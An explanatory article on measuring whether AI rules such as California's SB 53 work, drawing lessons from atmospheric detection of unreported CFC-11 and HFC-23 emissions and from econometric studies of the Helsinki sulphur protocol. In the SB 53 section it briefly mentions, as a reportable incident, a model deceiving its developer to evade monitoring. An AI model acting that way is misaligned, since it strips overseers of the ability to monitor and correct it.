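# How to tell from independent evidence whether AI rules work

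## What does it mean for an AI rule to work?

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, official rules and public commitments that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Each of these is a governance measure. For example, some governments restrict the export of advanced chips, others make the developers of very large models publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents, and several companies have promised to hold back models that turn out to be too dangerous. Nearly every measure has a stated effect, which is what its drafters said it should achieve, either in the text or elsewhere.

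Whether a rule has its stated effect is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because the people who know most are usually the people the rule binds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes what developers know and outsiders mostly don't: what data went into a model, which safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal tests. When a developer shares some of this, the result is a self-report, which may be accurate but which nobody else can confirm. Independent measurement is evidence whose collection, analysis and publication the regulated party does not control.

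### From adoption to outcome

After a government adopts a rule, several things have to happen before anything gets better. The companies it binds have to comply, meaning they do what it requires. Their compliance has to change how they behave in some way that matters, not just their paperwork. The new behaviour then has to change the final outcome, such as the number of people harmed.

A rule can succeed at any of these steps and fail at the next. A company that must publish a safety plan can comply fully by publishing one on time that describes exactly what it was already doing, without changing its behaviour. A rule that makes companies test models before release could change their behaviour, because they run many more tests, and still not reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues point to an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model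 does in real use.

Poor compliance also does not prove that a rule has no effect. Drivers who do 75 in a 70 zone are breaking the limit, but they may still be driving more slowly than they would without it.

This leaves three separate questions: whether companies obey the rule, whether the outcome improved, and whether the rule itself made a difference. Only the third is about effectiveness, which is the difference a rule makes to the result it was meant to change. Answering it requires estimating the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the rule. Suppose losses from AI-assisted fraud rise by 10% in the year after a new rule, but would have risen by 40% without it. The rule worked, though someone who looked only at the trend would conclude that it failed.

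### Whom a rule binds, and the unit that decides it

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

That number is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in floating point, a format close to scientific notation that computers use for many of the numbers they work with. Training a model consists mostly of this arithmetic. The computer runs the model on some data, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. FLOP is an amount, like litres, while chip makers quote speeds in FLOP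 per second, which is more like litres per minute. The two are easy to mix up in print. Bengio and colleagues note that people also use the word "compute" for the chips themselves, which adds to the confusion.

Ten thousand chips, each running nonstop at a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material modification.

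Legislators were worried about what a model might be able to do, such as help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. Nobody can tell in advance whether a model will have such abilities, but a developer can count, and even plan, the operations for training it before it exists. Training compute is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies can become less accurate over time. Developers can now improve a model's answers by applying more computing power when someone uses it, which a count of training compute leaves out, and Bengio and colleagues think this may weaken thresholds based on that count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to keep a way of replacing the metric as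 well as the number.

The same problem affects how studies measure results. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that most studies of AI productivity in public services measure time or money saved but not whether the services improved. Time saved is easy to count, and a study of an AI rule can make the same mistake by counting only the documents that companies file.

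### One reporting duty, step by step

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Counsel Stack, a legal website, reproduces the reporting duty in full.

Adoption is the easy step to check, because anyone can read the statute. The Office must also set up a reporting channel that the public can use, so anyone can find out whether it exists.

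Compliance can be measured as the share of discovered incidents that developers reported on time. The Office knows how many reports it received, but at first only the companies know how many incidents they discovered. If the Office receives no reports in a year, it can't tell from that alone whether there were no incidents or nobody reported them. Employees and outsiders could help it find out. The law protects certain employees who disclose a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and outsiders who notice something can file their own reports. Journalists can't get the reports through a public records request, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

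Under the law's definition, theft of a model's weights (its internal numbers) is in itself a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same goes for loss of control over a model. Harm from the kinds of catastrophe the law lists also counts, which can include more than a billion dollars of property damage with nobody injured. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, and it applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only where the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that doesn't report a harmless theft is complying with this reporting duty, so comparing the number of known thefts with the number of reports would give a badly wrong compliance rate.

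The next step is changed behaviour, by both the developer and the state. The developer has to find the cause of a fault and fix it. One could measure the time from discovery to repair, or how often the same fault comes back, but this requires the developer's own records or an auditor with access to them. Outsiders can see one sign of change, because a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. A reader could therefore notice a change that follows soon after a known incident. On the state's side, officials may pass reports on to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and legislators are well placed to ask what anyone did with them.

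The final outcome is harm, which is in one respect the easiest to observe from outside. Deaths and large losses leave death certificates, insurance claims and court filings that no AI developer controls, although somebody still has to connect them to a model. But the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses are rare, since they involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If such an event would happen once in 20 years on average without the law, and the law halved that rate, the chance of five years without one would be about 88% with the law and 78% without it, so five such years would be very weak evidence that the law works.

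The Office must also produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The contents will be anonymised and aggregated, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out for the news site CalMatters. A count of reviewed incidents is useful, but it lacks the total it should be compared with. If the count doubles from one year to the next, incidents may have become more common, or developers may have become better at noticing and reporting them, which would be good news.

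### What the rule was supposed to achieve

All of this presupposes an agreed aim, and SB 53 has several. In the act's opening findings, the California Legislature declared a need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks while sparing smaller companies the burden. It added that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that prompt reports let the government respond to emerging threats. In the last finding, it stated a more modest intent "to create more transparency" and said that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents innovation as an aim alongside public safety. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly gave the incident mechanism the narrower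 purpose of making sure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner".

These aims can conflict. If developers honestly report serious problems, transparency increases but public trust may well fall. Confidential reports may inform officials quickly without informing the public. On the most modest reading, the law succeeds if the state learns more than it used to, even if nobody is safer.

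Before anyone can test the law, they have to choose one aim and a quantity to stand for it. They also need a starting value, a date, and a size of change that would count as success. "The government is promptly informed" might become a target that, by the end of 2028, the Office hears of nine in ten reportable incidents within 15 days of their discovery. That is testable in principle, but the starting value is hard to establish because, before the reporting duty existed, developers had no such deadline and the Office had no such records. "Public trust" might become the answers to a fixed survey question, ideally one pollsters were already asking before the law took effect.

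People need to make these choices beforehand because otherwise they can pick whichever results suit them. The documents above contain roughly eight aims. If each independently had even odds of improving for reasons unrelated to the law, at least one would improve more than 99 times in 100. A supporter of the law could then point to that one, and an opponent could point to any that got worse.

### Independent in what respect?

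People call a measurement "independent" for different reasons. The data may come from a source other than the regulated party, someone else may pay for the work, or the regulated party may be unable to stop or edit the published result. A measurement can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) shows how a financially independent evaluator can still be barred from testing a product. An AI startup offered a prominent law school a licence for its new product. The school would be the paying customer, so the vendor had no financial hold over it. But a clause in the proposed licence prohibited any "test or review" of the system. If the school had not got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, it would have had independent funding but no data of its own and nothing to publish.

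California's yearly incident report will rely largely on facts from developers, although a state office will write it at the state's expense and developers cannot veto it. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise developers' trade secrets or cybersecurity. An outside testing firm hired by a developer can run the model and collect its own data, but the developer pays the firm and may, depending on the contract, decide what anyone else can read. SB 53 requires large developers to write their own summaries of how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

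The source of the evidence is probably the first thing to check. Even an honest, well-funded analyst who is free to publish anything will publish a wrong answer if the worst incidents are missing from the record.

### What reviewers have found so far

Reviews of AI governance fairly consistently report a shortage of evidence. In *Toward Effective AI Governance*, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) examined nine earlier reviews and found that few described governance mechanisms in enough detail to act on. They also found gaps in empirical validation. All nine reviews came from two publishers of computing and engineering research, so they could easily have missed work in law or political science journals. Ho and colleagues, writing on the related subject of evaluating AI systems in use, call current practice "strikingly thin" and name independence and resources as the central institutional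 problems.

There is some evidence on the early steps of the chain. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that verified implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements, which leaves at least 28 unverified. Agencies did not necessarily ignore those requirements, since an agency may have done the work and published nothing. The same paper notes that studies of this sort have largely looked at one kind of output or one stage of implementation, so they cover only part of the chain.

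Bengio and colleagues give the broadest assessment of the later steps, and conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited". Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but outside checks on whether they follow them are scarce, partly because there is little public information and no standard external audit. An earlier study cited in the review found that companies kept some voluntary commitments better than others. Bengio and colleagues judge it too early to assess the effects of SB 53 and other new laws in detail. Their review covers work published before December 2025, and SB 53, a California law, did not take effect until January 2026.

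The measures are so new, and the information so closely held, that the literature would look thin whether or not the rules worked, so none of this is evidence that they fail. Rules that mainly produce information could fix some of the shortage, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which compared policies across several jurisdictions, found "significant room for progress" in passing them. Incident reporting is one such rule. Bengio and colleagues cite the lack of it as one reason nobody can yet tell how well current safety practices reduce risk. California's reporting duty therefore needs testing itself and could also provide data for testing other rules.

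## How did air measurements test the Montreal Protocol?

AI rules are too new to offer a good case of outsiders catching a false or incomplete report, but an older environmental treaty offers one. Under the Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, governments phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every year, each member country tells the treaty's office, the Ozone Secretariat, how much of each chemical it made. But the chemicals end up in the air, where anyone with a good enough instrument can measure them.

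A bottom-up estimate of a gas's total emissions adds up individual reports or known sources, such as the output of each factory and the leakage from old equipment. A top-down estimate infers the total from outside observation, in this case from air samples. If the two disagree by more than their margins of error, either a report is wrong, a source is missing from the list, or scientists have misunderstood the atmosphere. Scientists took years to work out which explanation was right for a gas called CFC-11, and they still haven't done so for another, HFC-23.

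### A decline that slowed

CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon that manufacturers used mainly to make the bubbles in insulating foam. It has no known natural source. World production peaked in the 1980s at about 350,000 tonnes a year, and the treaty required countries to end production by 2010 for all uses that release the gas into the air. After that, countries reported making a total of less than 500 tonnes a year, according to *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet from NOAA, the US agency that ran the measurements.

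Scientists expected emissions to fall gradually, because the foam in old buildings, fridges and landfills still leaks CFC-11. As this store, which specialists call the bank, runs down, less should leak each year. The concentration in the air should then fall faster, up to a limit of about 2% a year that depends on how quickly the atmosphere destroys the gas.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed, although it had been projected to speed up. The concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. All three of NOAA's measurement systems detected the change. The team inferred that emissions rose from 54 ± 3 gigagrams a year in 2002–2012 to 67 ± 3 in 2014–2016, an increase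 of 13 ± 5.

The global trend alone would have been weak evidence, because other things can slow a decline, so the team also compared the two hemispheres. Most emissions of gases like CFC-11 come from the north, and air takes roughly a year to mix across the equator, so a gas that people are still releasing is slightly more concentrated in the north. For CFC-11, this difference grew by half after 2012, returning to a size last seen in the late 1990s, when countries still reported substantial production. Slower mixing across the equator could also widen the difference, but it would do the same for other industrial gases, and the team found no sign of that.

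More evidence came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which sometimes receives polluted air from Asia. Every autumn since 2009, two gases that industry in eastern Asia emits in large amounts, the refrigerant HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane, had risen and fallen together there. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The team traced the winds on those days back to eastern Asia. It's hard to see how a change high in the atmosphere could make CFC-11 rise and fall with an industrial solvent. The Mauna Loa measurements could not show how much CFC-11 anyone was emitting, though, or from which country.

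### How to get from a concentration to an emission

The calculation is a kind of bookkeeping called a mass balance. Whatever people emit in a year must equal the change in the amount in the atmosphere plus the amount that the atmosphere destroyed:

emissions = yearly change in stock + stock ÷ lifetime

The lifetime of CFC-11 is how long a molecule survives on average. Montzka and colleagues used 57.5 years, so the atmosphere destroys about 1.7% (1/57.5) of its CFC-11 each year. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24 gigagrams.

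Around the middle of 2002–2012 the concentration was about 245 parts per trillion, so the atmosphere held 245 × 24 = 5,880 gigagrams. It destroyed 5,880 ÷ 57.5 = 102 gigagrams a year, but the stock fell by only 2.1 × 24 = 50 a year, so about 52 a year must have been emitted. That is within the error of the team's estimate of 54 ± 3, which came from a slightly more elaborate model that splits the atmosphere into three boxes. For 2015–2017, with a concentration of about 230 parts per trillion and NOAA's figure of 1.1 for the yearly fall, the same calculation gives 96 − 26 = 70 gigagrams a year. The team's estimate for 2014–2016 was 67 ± 3.

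The emissions estimate depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. Replacing 57.5 years with the rounded figure of about 50 in NOAA's fact sheet raises the estimate for 2002–2012 from 52 to 67 gigagrams, a shift about as large as the rise the scientists were trying to detect. But a wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods by almost the same amount, so the rise between them is 18 gigagrams with a lifetime of 57.5 years and 17 with a lifetime of 50. A mass balance is therefore much better at detecting a change in emissions than at measuring their level, as long as the lifetime doesn't change between the two periods.

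Testing with air measurements is also slow. Emissions of thirteen gigagrams a year add only about half a part per trillion to the concentration, and the yearly decline already varied by about 0.3 parts per trillion from year to year. One odd year is therefore weak evidence, which is presumably partly why a change that began in 2013 wasn't published until 2018.

The estimate of excess CFC-11 emissions depends on the baseline. The headline figure of 13 gigagrams a year is the rise above an earlier average. NOAA had expected the concentration to fall by 2.5 parts per trillion a year by 2015–2017, but it fell by only 1.1, a difference equivalent to roughly 34 gigagrams of emissions a year. This larger figure is the excess over what would be emitted if nobody made any CFC-11 and the bank drained as projected. Some of it may come from errors in the projection, because the decline had already been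 slower than expected in the decade before 2012. Montzka and colleagues took that earlier shortfall as a sign that scientists did not fully understand where CFC-11 comes from and where it goes.

### Was it really new production?

CFC-11 breaks down mainly in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split it. If winds carry less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, or bring less of the air depleted of CFC-11 back down, the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even if emissions don't rise. In the formula, this is a change in the lifetime. The circulation varies, and in late 2015 and early 2016 there was a large El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disturbs winds worldwide.

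To test this, the team ran three-dimensional models of the atmosphere using reconstructions of the actual weather. The simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one when emissions were held constant after 2012, and more slowly when emissions included the full rise from the simple calculation. The team concluded that as much as half of that rise may have been an error in the simple method, which would leave 6 or 7 gigagrams a year instead of 13, but that the error could not explain the whole rise. The measured north–south difference grew by half, and it did not grow in any run with constant emissions.

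Old foam, the most obvious innocent source of the extra emissions, probably doesn't explain the rise. NOAA calculated that the bank of CFC-11 in foam, about 1,000 gigagrams by then, would have had to go from leaking 3.5% of its contents a year to leaking 7% within about ten years. As far as anyone knows, foam doesn't behave like that. Demolishing old buildings should add only small amounts, slowly, and first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. Separate measurements showed that American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Stockpiles outside foam were too small to explain the rise.

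Factories can also make some CFC-11 by accident when they produce other chemicals such as HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues thought the amounts would be fairly small, and that producers would capture most of this CFC-11 and then recycle or destroy it. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

This argument ruled out other explanations, so it would be weakened if it had missed one. I guess a government accused on this evidence alone could have dragged out the dispute for years.

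### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations are good for measuring global totals because the air that reaches them is well mixed, but that mixing also makes it hard to locate a source. To find one, scientists need stations close enough to detect plumes before they spread out. Two happened to be in the right place: Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Both measure the air many times a day.

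The method, called inverse modelling, works backwards from the readings to the emissions. A weather model can show where the air in a sample had been over the previous days or weeks, and so how much a gigagram of emissions from each area would have raised the reading. Suppose there are only two areas, A and B. On Monday the wind comes mostly over A, so each gigagram a year from A adds 2 units to the reading and each gigagram from B adds half a unit. On Tuesday it comes mostly over B, so A adds half a unit per gigagram and B adds 2. If the readings are 15 units above background on Monday and 7.5 on Tuesday, only one pair of emissions fits: 7 gigagrams a year from A and 2 from B.

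Real cases have many areas, thousands of readings, and errors in both the readings and the wind data, so many different maps fit about equally well. Modellers therefore start with a first guess at the map and adjust it to fit the readings better. But an area from which air seldom reaches a station keeps roughly its starting value, so the map can look complete while some of it is still mostly guesswork.

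Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, applied the method to the Gosan and Hateruma records. They found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They found no significant increase in neighbouring countries or in the other parts of the world with suitable measurements.

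Subtracting eastern China's 7 gigagrams a year from the global rise of 13 leaves 6 unlocated. If the two errors are independent, the remainder is 6 ± 6, so it could be zero. If the circulation accounted for half of the apparent global rise, eastern China would explain all of the other half. But large parts of the world, including western China, had no station near enough to rule them out as sources. The 2022 assessment of the ozone layer, which NOAA summarises, identified a source region for "at least half" of the unexpected emissions.

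The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that foam makers in several Chinese provinces had told its investigators they were using CFC-11. China's environment ministry then sent inspectors to foam factories and chemical plants around the country, and announced seizures, closures and prosecutions. The quantities it reported finding were tiny compared with emissions of thousands of tonnes a year. Inspectors may have missed most of the trade, or most of it may have stopped before they arrived. Air measurements can't show which happened, but they can show whether the emissions stopped.

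Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used the same two stations and found that the region emitted 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams of CFC-11 in 2019. That was 10 ± 3 gigagrams less than the annual emissions of 2014–2017, and no higher than the 7.2 ± 1.5 gigagrams a year of 2008–2012. They also found that after 2013, emissions had been higher than expected for both carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, which factories often make alongside it. This is further evidence that the extra CFC-11 came from new production rather than leaking foam.

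Those two gases declined one to two years before CFC-11 did, which makes sense because newly made foam keeps leaking CFC-11 after production stops. Production may therefore have started to fall around the time the first paper came out in May 2018, or even earlier. The measurements are strong evidence that somebody broke the rules and later stopped, but weaker evidence for the popular account that being found out made them stop.

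### HFC-23, where the gap persists

HFC-23 is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. It does little damage to the ozone layer but is a very powerful greenhouse gas, and the parties brought it under the treaty with the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Countries that ratified the amendment have had to destroy the by-product "to the extent practicable" since January 2020, or since they ratified if that was later.

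Montzka also led the work on this gas for the Scientific Assessment Panel, the treaty's scientific advisers. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) found in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* that the world emitted 14.2 ± 0.7 gigagrams of HFC-23 in 2023. That was 11.4 to 12.8 gigagrams more than expected from official reports. At the midpoint of that range, the reports account for only about 2 gigagrams, roughly a seventh of actual emissions. A broader count by the treaty's technical advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), includes all the other industrial sources they know of and totals 1.6 to 3.7 gigagrams. Actual emissions would still be about four to nine times that.

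The emissions estimate from air measurements is more certain for HFC-23 than it was for CFC-11. A molecule of HFC-23 weighs about half as much as one of CFC-11, so one part per trillion is about 12.2 gigagrams. The concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion in 2023, to 36.8, which added 11.8 gigagrams to the atmosphere. The gas lasts about 228 years, so only about 2 gigagrams broke down that year. Adding the two amounts gives emissions of just under 14 gigagrams. Most of that total comes from the rise, which instruments measure directly. An error of about 50 years in the lifetime would change the total by only about half a gigagram. A satellite instrument has also recorded almost the same yearly rise as the ground stations.

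From 1995 to 2014, measured and expected emissions of HFC-23 agreed to within about a gigagram on average. For some of that time, factories in developing countries, mostly in China, were destroying large amounts of the gas (close to 10 gigagrams a year in 2010 and 2011) under a United Nations scheme that verified the destruction. Starting in 2015, a few developing countries reported a large increase in the amount they destroyed or used up, more than 15 gigagrams a year. Expected emissions fell sharply but measured emissions did not, and the gap between them grew from almost nothing to about 15 gigagrams within five years.

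Some of the reported destruction may never have happened. Montzka and colleagues list this as one possibility, alongside an unknown source or a known source that emits more than people think. Either source would have to have started growing in 2015. TEAP has looked for such a source and found nothing that would explain the size of the gap or its sudden start. That makes the first explanation more likely, just as ruling out old foam made new production more likely for CFC-11, but nobody has evidence equivalent to the Shandong result to support it.

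The closest evidence again comes from Gosan. Measurements there indicate that eastern China emitted 5.6 ± 0.7 gigagrams in 2023, while China reported 0.9 for the whole country. China also reported generating 19.2 gigagrams of the by-product, so by its own figures it kept about 95% out of the air. If the emissions detected at Gosan all came from that by-product, China kept at most about 71% out. The difference between the measured and reported emissions would explain around 40% of the global gap.

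All the regional estimates together come to 6.1 gigagrams, or 43% of the global total, which leaves about 8 gigagrams of emissions with no known location. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States make HCFC-22 but have had no regional estimate since 2019, because no suitable station covers them. Together they reported only 7% of the world's HFC-23 generation, about 1.7 gigagrams, so even venting all of it would explain only a small part of the missing 8. Either the missing emissions come from parts of China and other countries that the stations don't cover, or some countries generate far more than they report, or there is a source that nobody has identified.

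One proposed source of HFC-23 is the breakdown of some newer refrigerants after they escape into the air. Montzka and colleagues estimated that this produces less than 0.22 gigagrams a year, and probably much less. EFCTC, a trade body for the fluorocarbon industry, argued that the newer refrigerants produced less than 0.017 gigagrams in 2022. The industry has an interest in the lower figure, but even the higher one is under 2% of the gap.

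Emissions in 2023 were 16% below their 2018–2019 peak, even though factories made 15% more HCFC-22 than in 2019. Producers may well be destroying more of the by-product than they used to, though they could still be overstating how much. Most of the fall came before 2022, and the change from 2022 to 2023 was within the margin of error.

### What the parties did about it

The parties have mostly responded by asking for more information. In 2023 they requested a scientific report on HFC-23, and in 2024 they asked both panels to update their findings. The mismatch between monitoring and reporting was among the more contentious subjects at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The parties adopted another decision on HFC-23 emissions at that meeting, and TEAP (2026) listed a September 2026 report in response. They also adopted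 a decision on improving regional air monitoring, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) recorded.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol met again in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted a decision encouraging countries to voluntarily share emissions data derived from observations, along with any related analysis, and asking the scientists for further work. The parties also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but they made no decision on stations and could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for potential host countries. They also failed to agree on another proposal, which covered data reporting and illegal trade.

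CFC-11 drew a crackdown within about a year, whereas HFC-23 has drawn only a series of reports over a decade of discrepancies. This is probably due in part to the rules themselves. CFC-11 production was banned, so any new factory was illegal and a government could treat those responsible as criminals. HFC-23 comes from factories that are allowed to operate, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" leaves plenty of room to argue about how much they may release. Location also matters. The CFC-11 finding pointed to two provinces, so inspectors knew where to look, but more than half of HFC-23 emissions have not been traced to a location.

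### What made detection possible

Air mixes globally, so gas released in Shandong reaches Hawaii. An emitter can hide the factory and falsify the accounts but can't stop the gas from spreading. Mixing also makes the source harder to locate, which is why researchers estimated the global total about a year before they found where the gas came from.

The trace also has to last. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists who miss a release one year can still find it in the next year's total. They could detect a gas that vanished within days only if they were measuring nearby at the time. But a long life also makes a new release harder to detect, because the air still holds much of what people emitted earlier. The 13 extra gigagrams a year entered a stock of more than 5,000 gigagrams.

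Interpreting the slower decline in CFC-11 also required knowing how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas. A temporary change in that rate put up to half of the apparent rise in emissions in doubt. HFC-23 emissions are easier to estimate because so little of the gas breaks down.

The air measurements had to be compared with countries' own reports. Emissions of 67 gigagrams were suspicious only because countries were required to report production and had reported almost none. Even a false report was useful, because it committed a country to a number that others could check. Repeating this with AI would require both reports of that kind and a trace that developers can't withhold.

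Finally, scientists could take these measurements without the emitter's permission. NOAA derived the global figures from 12 remote sites, and the stations that located the source were in South Korea and Japan. This was partly luck, because the wind carries air from eastern China to places where other governments run good instruments. A factory deep inside a large country might be out of range of every station that its government doesn't control. Closing the remaining gaps in the network would mean putting instruments in countries that may not like the results, and those countries would have to agree.

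## How can a rule's effect be told apart from what would have happened anyway?

Air samples can show that emissions of a gas fell, but not how far they would have fallen without a treaty. To estimate that, researchers compare something the rule affected with something it did not. They often disagree about what to compare. For a treaty on sulphur pollution, that choice has largely determined whether the treaty looks like a success or a failure.

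### Before and after

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which can travel thousands of kilometres on the wind before it comes down and acidifies lakes. In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution, but it set no targets. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required each country that ratified it to cut its sulphur emissions to at least 30% below their 1980 level by 1993.

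InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, reports that all 21 parties met the target and together cut their emissions by more than half. It attributes these cuts to the protocol.

This compares emissions before and after, so it assumes that emissions would otherwise have stayed at their 1980 level, which is very unlikely. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) points out that most European countries had already begun to cut sulphur by the early 1980s, when discussions of the protocol began. The 1980 baseline also gave countries credit for any cuts they made in the five years before they could sign. A country that replaced its coal plants with nuclear ones in 1982, for unrelated reasons, could have made most of the required cut before it signed.

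### Comparing two changes

Some European countries never ratified the protocol, and their emissions are a clue to what would have happened without it. The design called difference-in-differences takes the change in the group that the rule affected and subtracts the change in a group that it didn't:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose the countries that ratified the treaty cut their emissions from 100 units to 60, while the others went from 50 to 35. The changes are −40 and −15, so the estimated effect of the treaty is −40 − (−15) = −25 units. A before-and-after comparison of the ratifying countries alone would have given an estimate of −40 units.

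The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. "The same amount" can mean equal tonnages or equal shares. If both groups would have shed equal tonnages, the rule's effect is 25 units. If they would have shed equal shares, the effect is 10 percentage points, or 10 units, because the ratifiers cut 40% and the others 30%. Both calculations are correct, so the analyst has to decide which assumption suits countries with different starting levels. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the rule, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

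Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, made this kind of comparison for the Helsinki Protocol, using data from 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. They took particular care to account for countries choosing whether to join. Countries that ratified the protocol cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had "no discernible effect". If this finding and the UN's account are both right, every party obeyed the treaty, but the treaty made no measurable difference.

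Aakvik and Tjøtta used a longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002, and compared yearly percentage changes instead of absolute levels. Eighteen of the countries had ratified the protocol by 1993. After allowing for economic growth, population and whatever affected all countries in a given year, they found that emissions fell about 6% a year faster in ratifying countries from 1986 to 1993. But emissions in some countries may have been falling faster for unrelated reasons. When Aakvik and Tjøtta allowed for each country's own long-run growth rate, the estimate halved to 3.1% a year, with a standard error of 2.1. The 95% range runs from a cut of about 7% a year to a rise of 1%.

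The pair also tested whether chance could produce such a result, by inventing 1,000 fake protocols and assigning them to countries at random. If the fake protocols often seem to cut emissions by 3% a year, the real one's 3% could also be chance. The real protocol's effect stood out clearly under one method of drawing the fakes, weakly under two, and not at all under the most realistic one, which kept the actual treaty years and changed only the countries. They concluded that nobody could yet say definitively whether the protocol had worked.

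In the published version, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) also let each country's growth path bend over time, and reported no significant effect. The earlier version had tentatively found an effect using the same countries and years, so changing the model was enough to change the result.

A cut of 3.1% a year, kept up for eight years, leaves emissions about 22% lower, yet the 2007 analysis couldn't distinguish an effect of that size from zero. "No significant effect" in such a study often means that the data are too noisy to tell, so it helps to check the range of effects that the data leave open before concluding that a rule failed.

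### Building a comparison country

When no single country resembles the one under study, a mixture might. The synthetic control method gives each unaffected country a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and chooses them so that the weighted average follows the affected country as closely as possible before the rule. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Here is an example with invented emissions:

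| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected country | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Country A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 84 |
| Country B | 100 | 80 | 60 | 45 |
| Two-thirds A, one-third B | 100 | 90 | 80 | 71 |

Neither A nor B is much like the affected country, but the mixture matches it exactly for three years. In year 4 the mixture is at 71 and the affected country is at 60, so the rule's estimated effect is an 11-unit cut in emissions.

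The assumption is that a mixture which matched before the rule would have kept matching without it. This is more believable after ten years of matching than after three, because a few data points can easily match by luck. The rule must also have no effect on the comparison countries. If A's government copies its neighbour's policy, A's emissions fall too, and the method underestimates the rule's effect.

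Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, applied the method to the Helsinki Protocol. Earlier studies had mostly used governments' own reports of their emissions under the convention. Isaksen instead used a worldwide database going back to 1970, whose compilers estimated emissions from reported economic activity and an assumed rate of emissions per unit of activity. With this wider coverage, Isaksen could choose comparison countries outside Europe, where spillovers should be weaker, and exclude Germany and the countries disrupted by the Soviet collapse. With 1980 as the starting year, sulphur emissions in the ratifying countries were 23% below their synthetic counterparts after five years and 22% below after ten.

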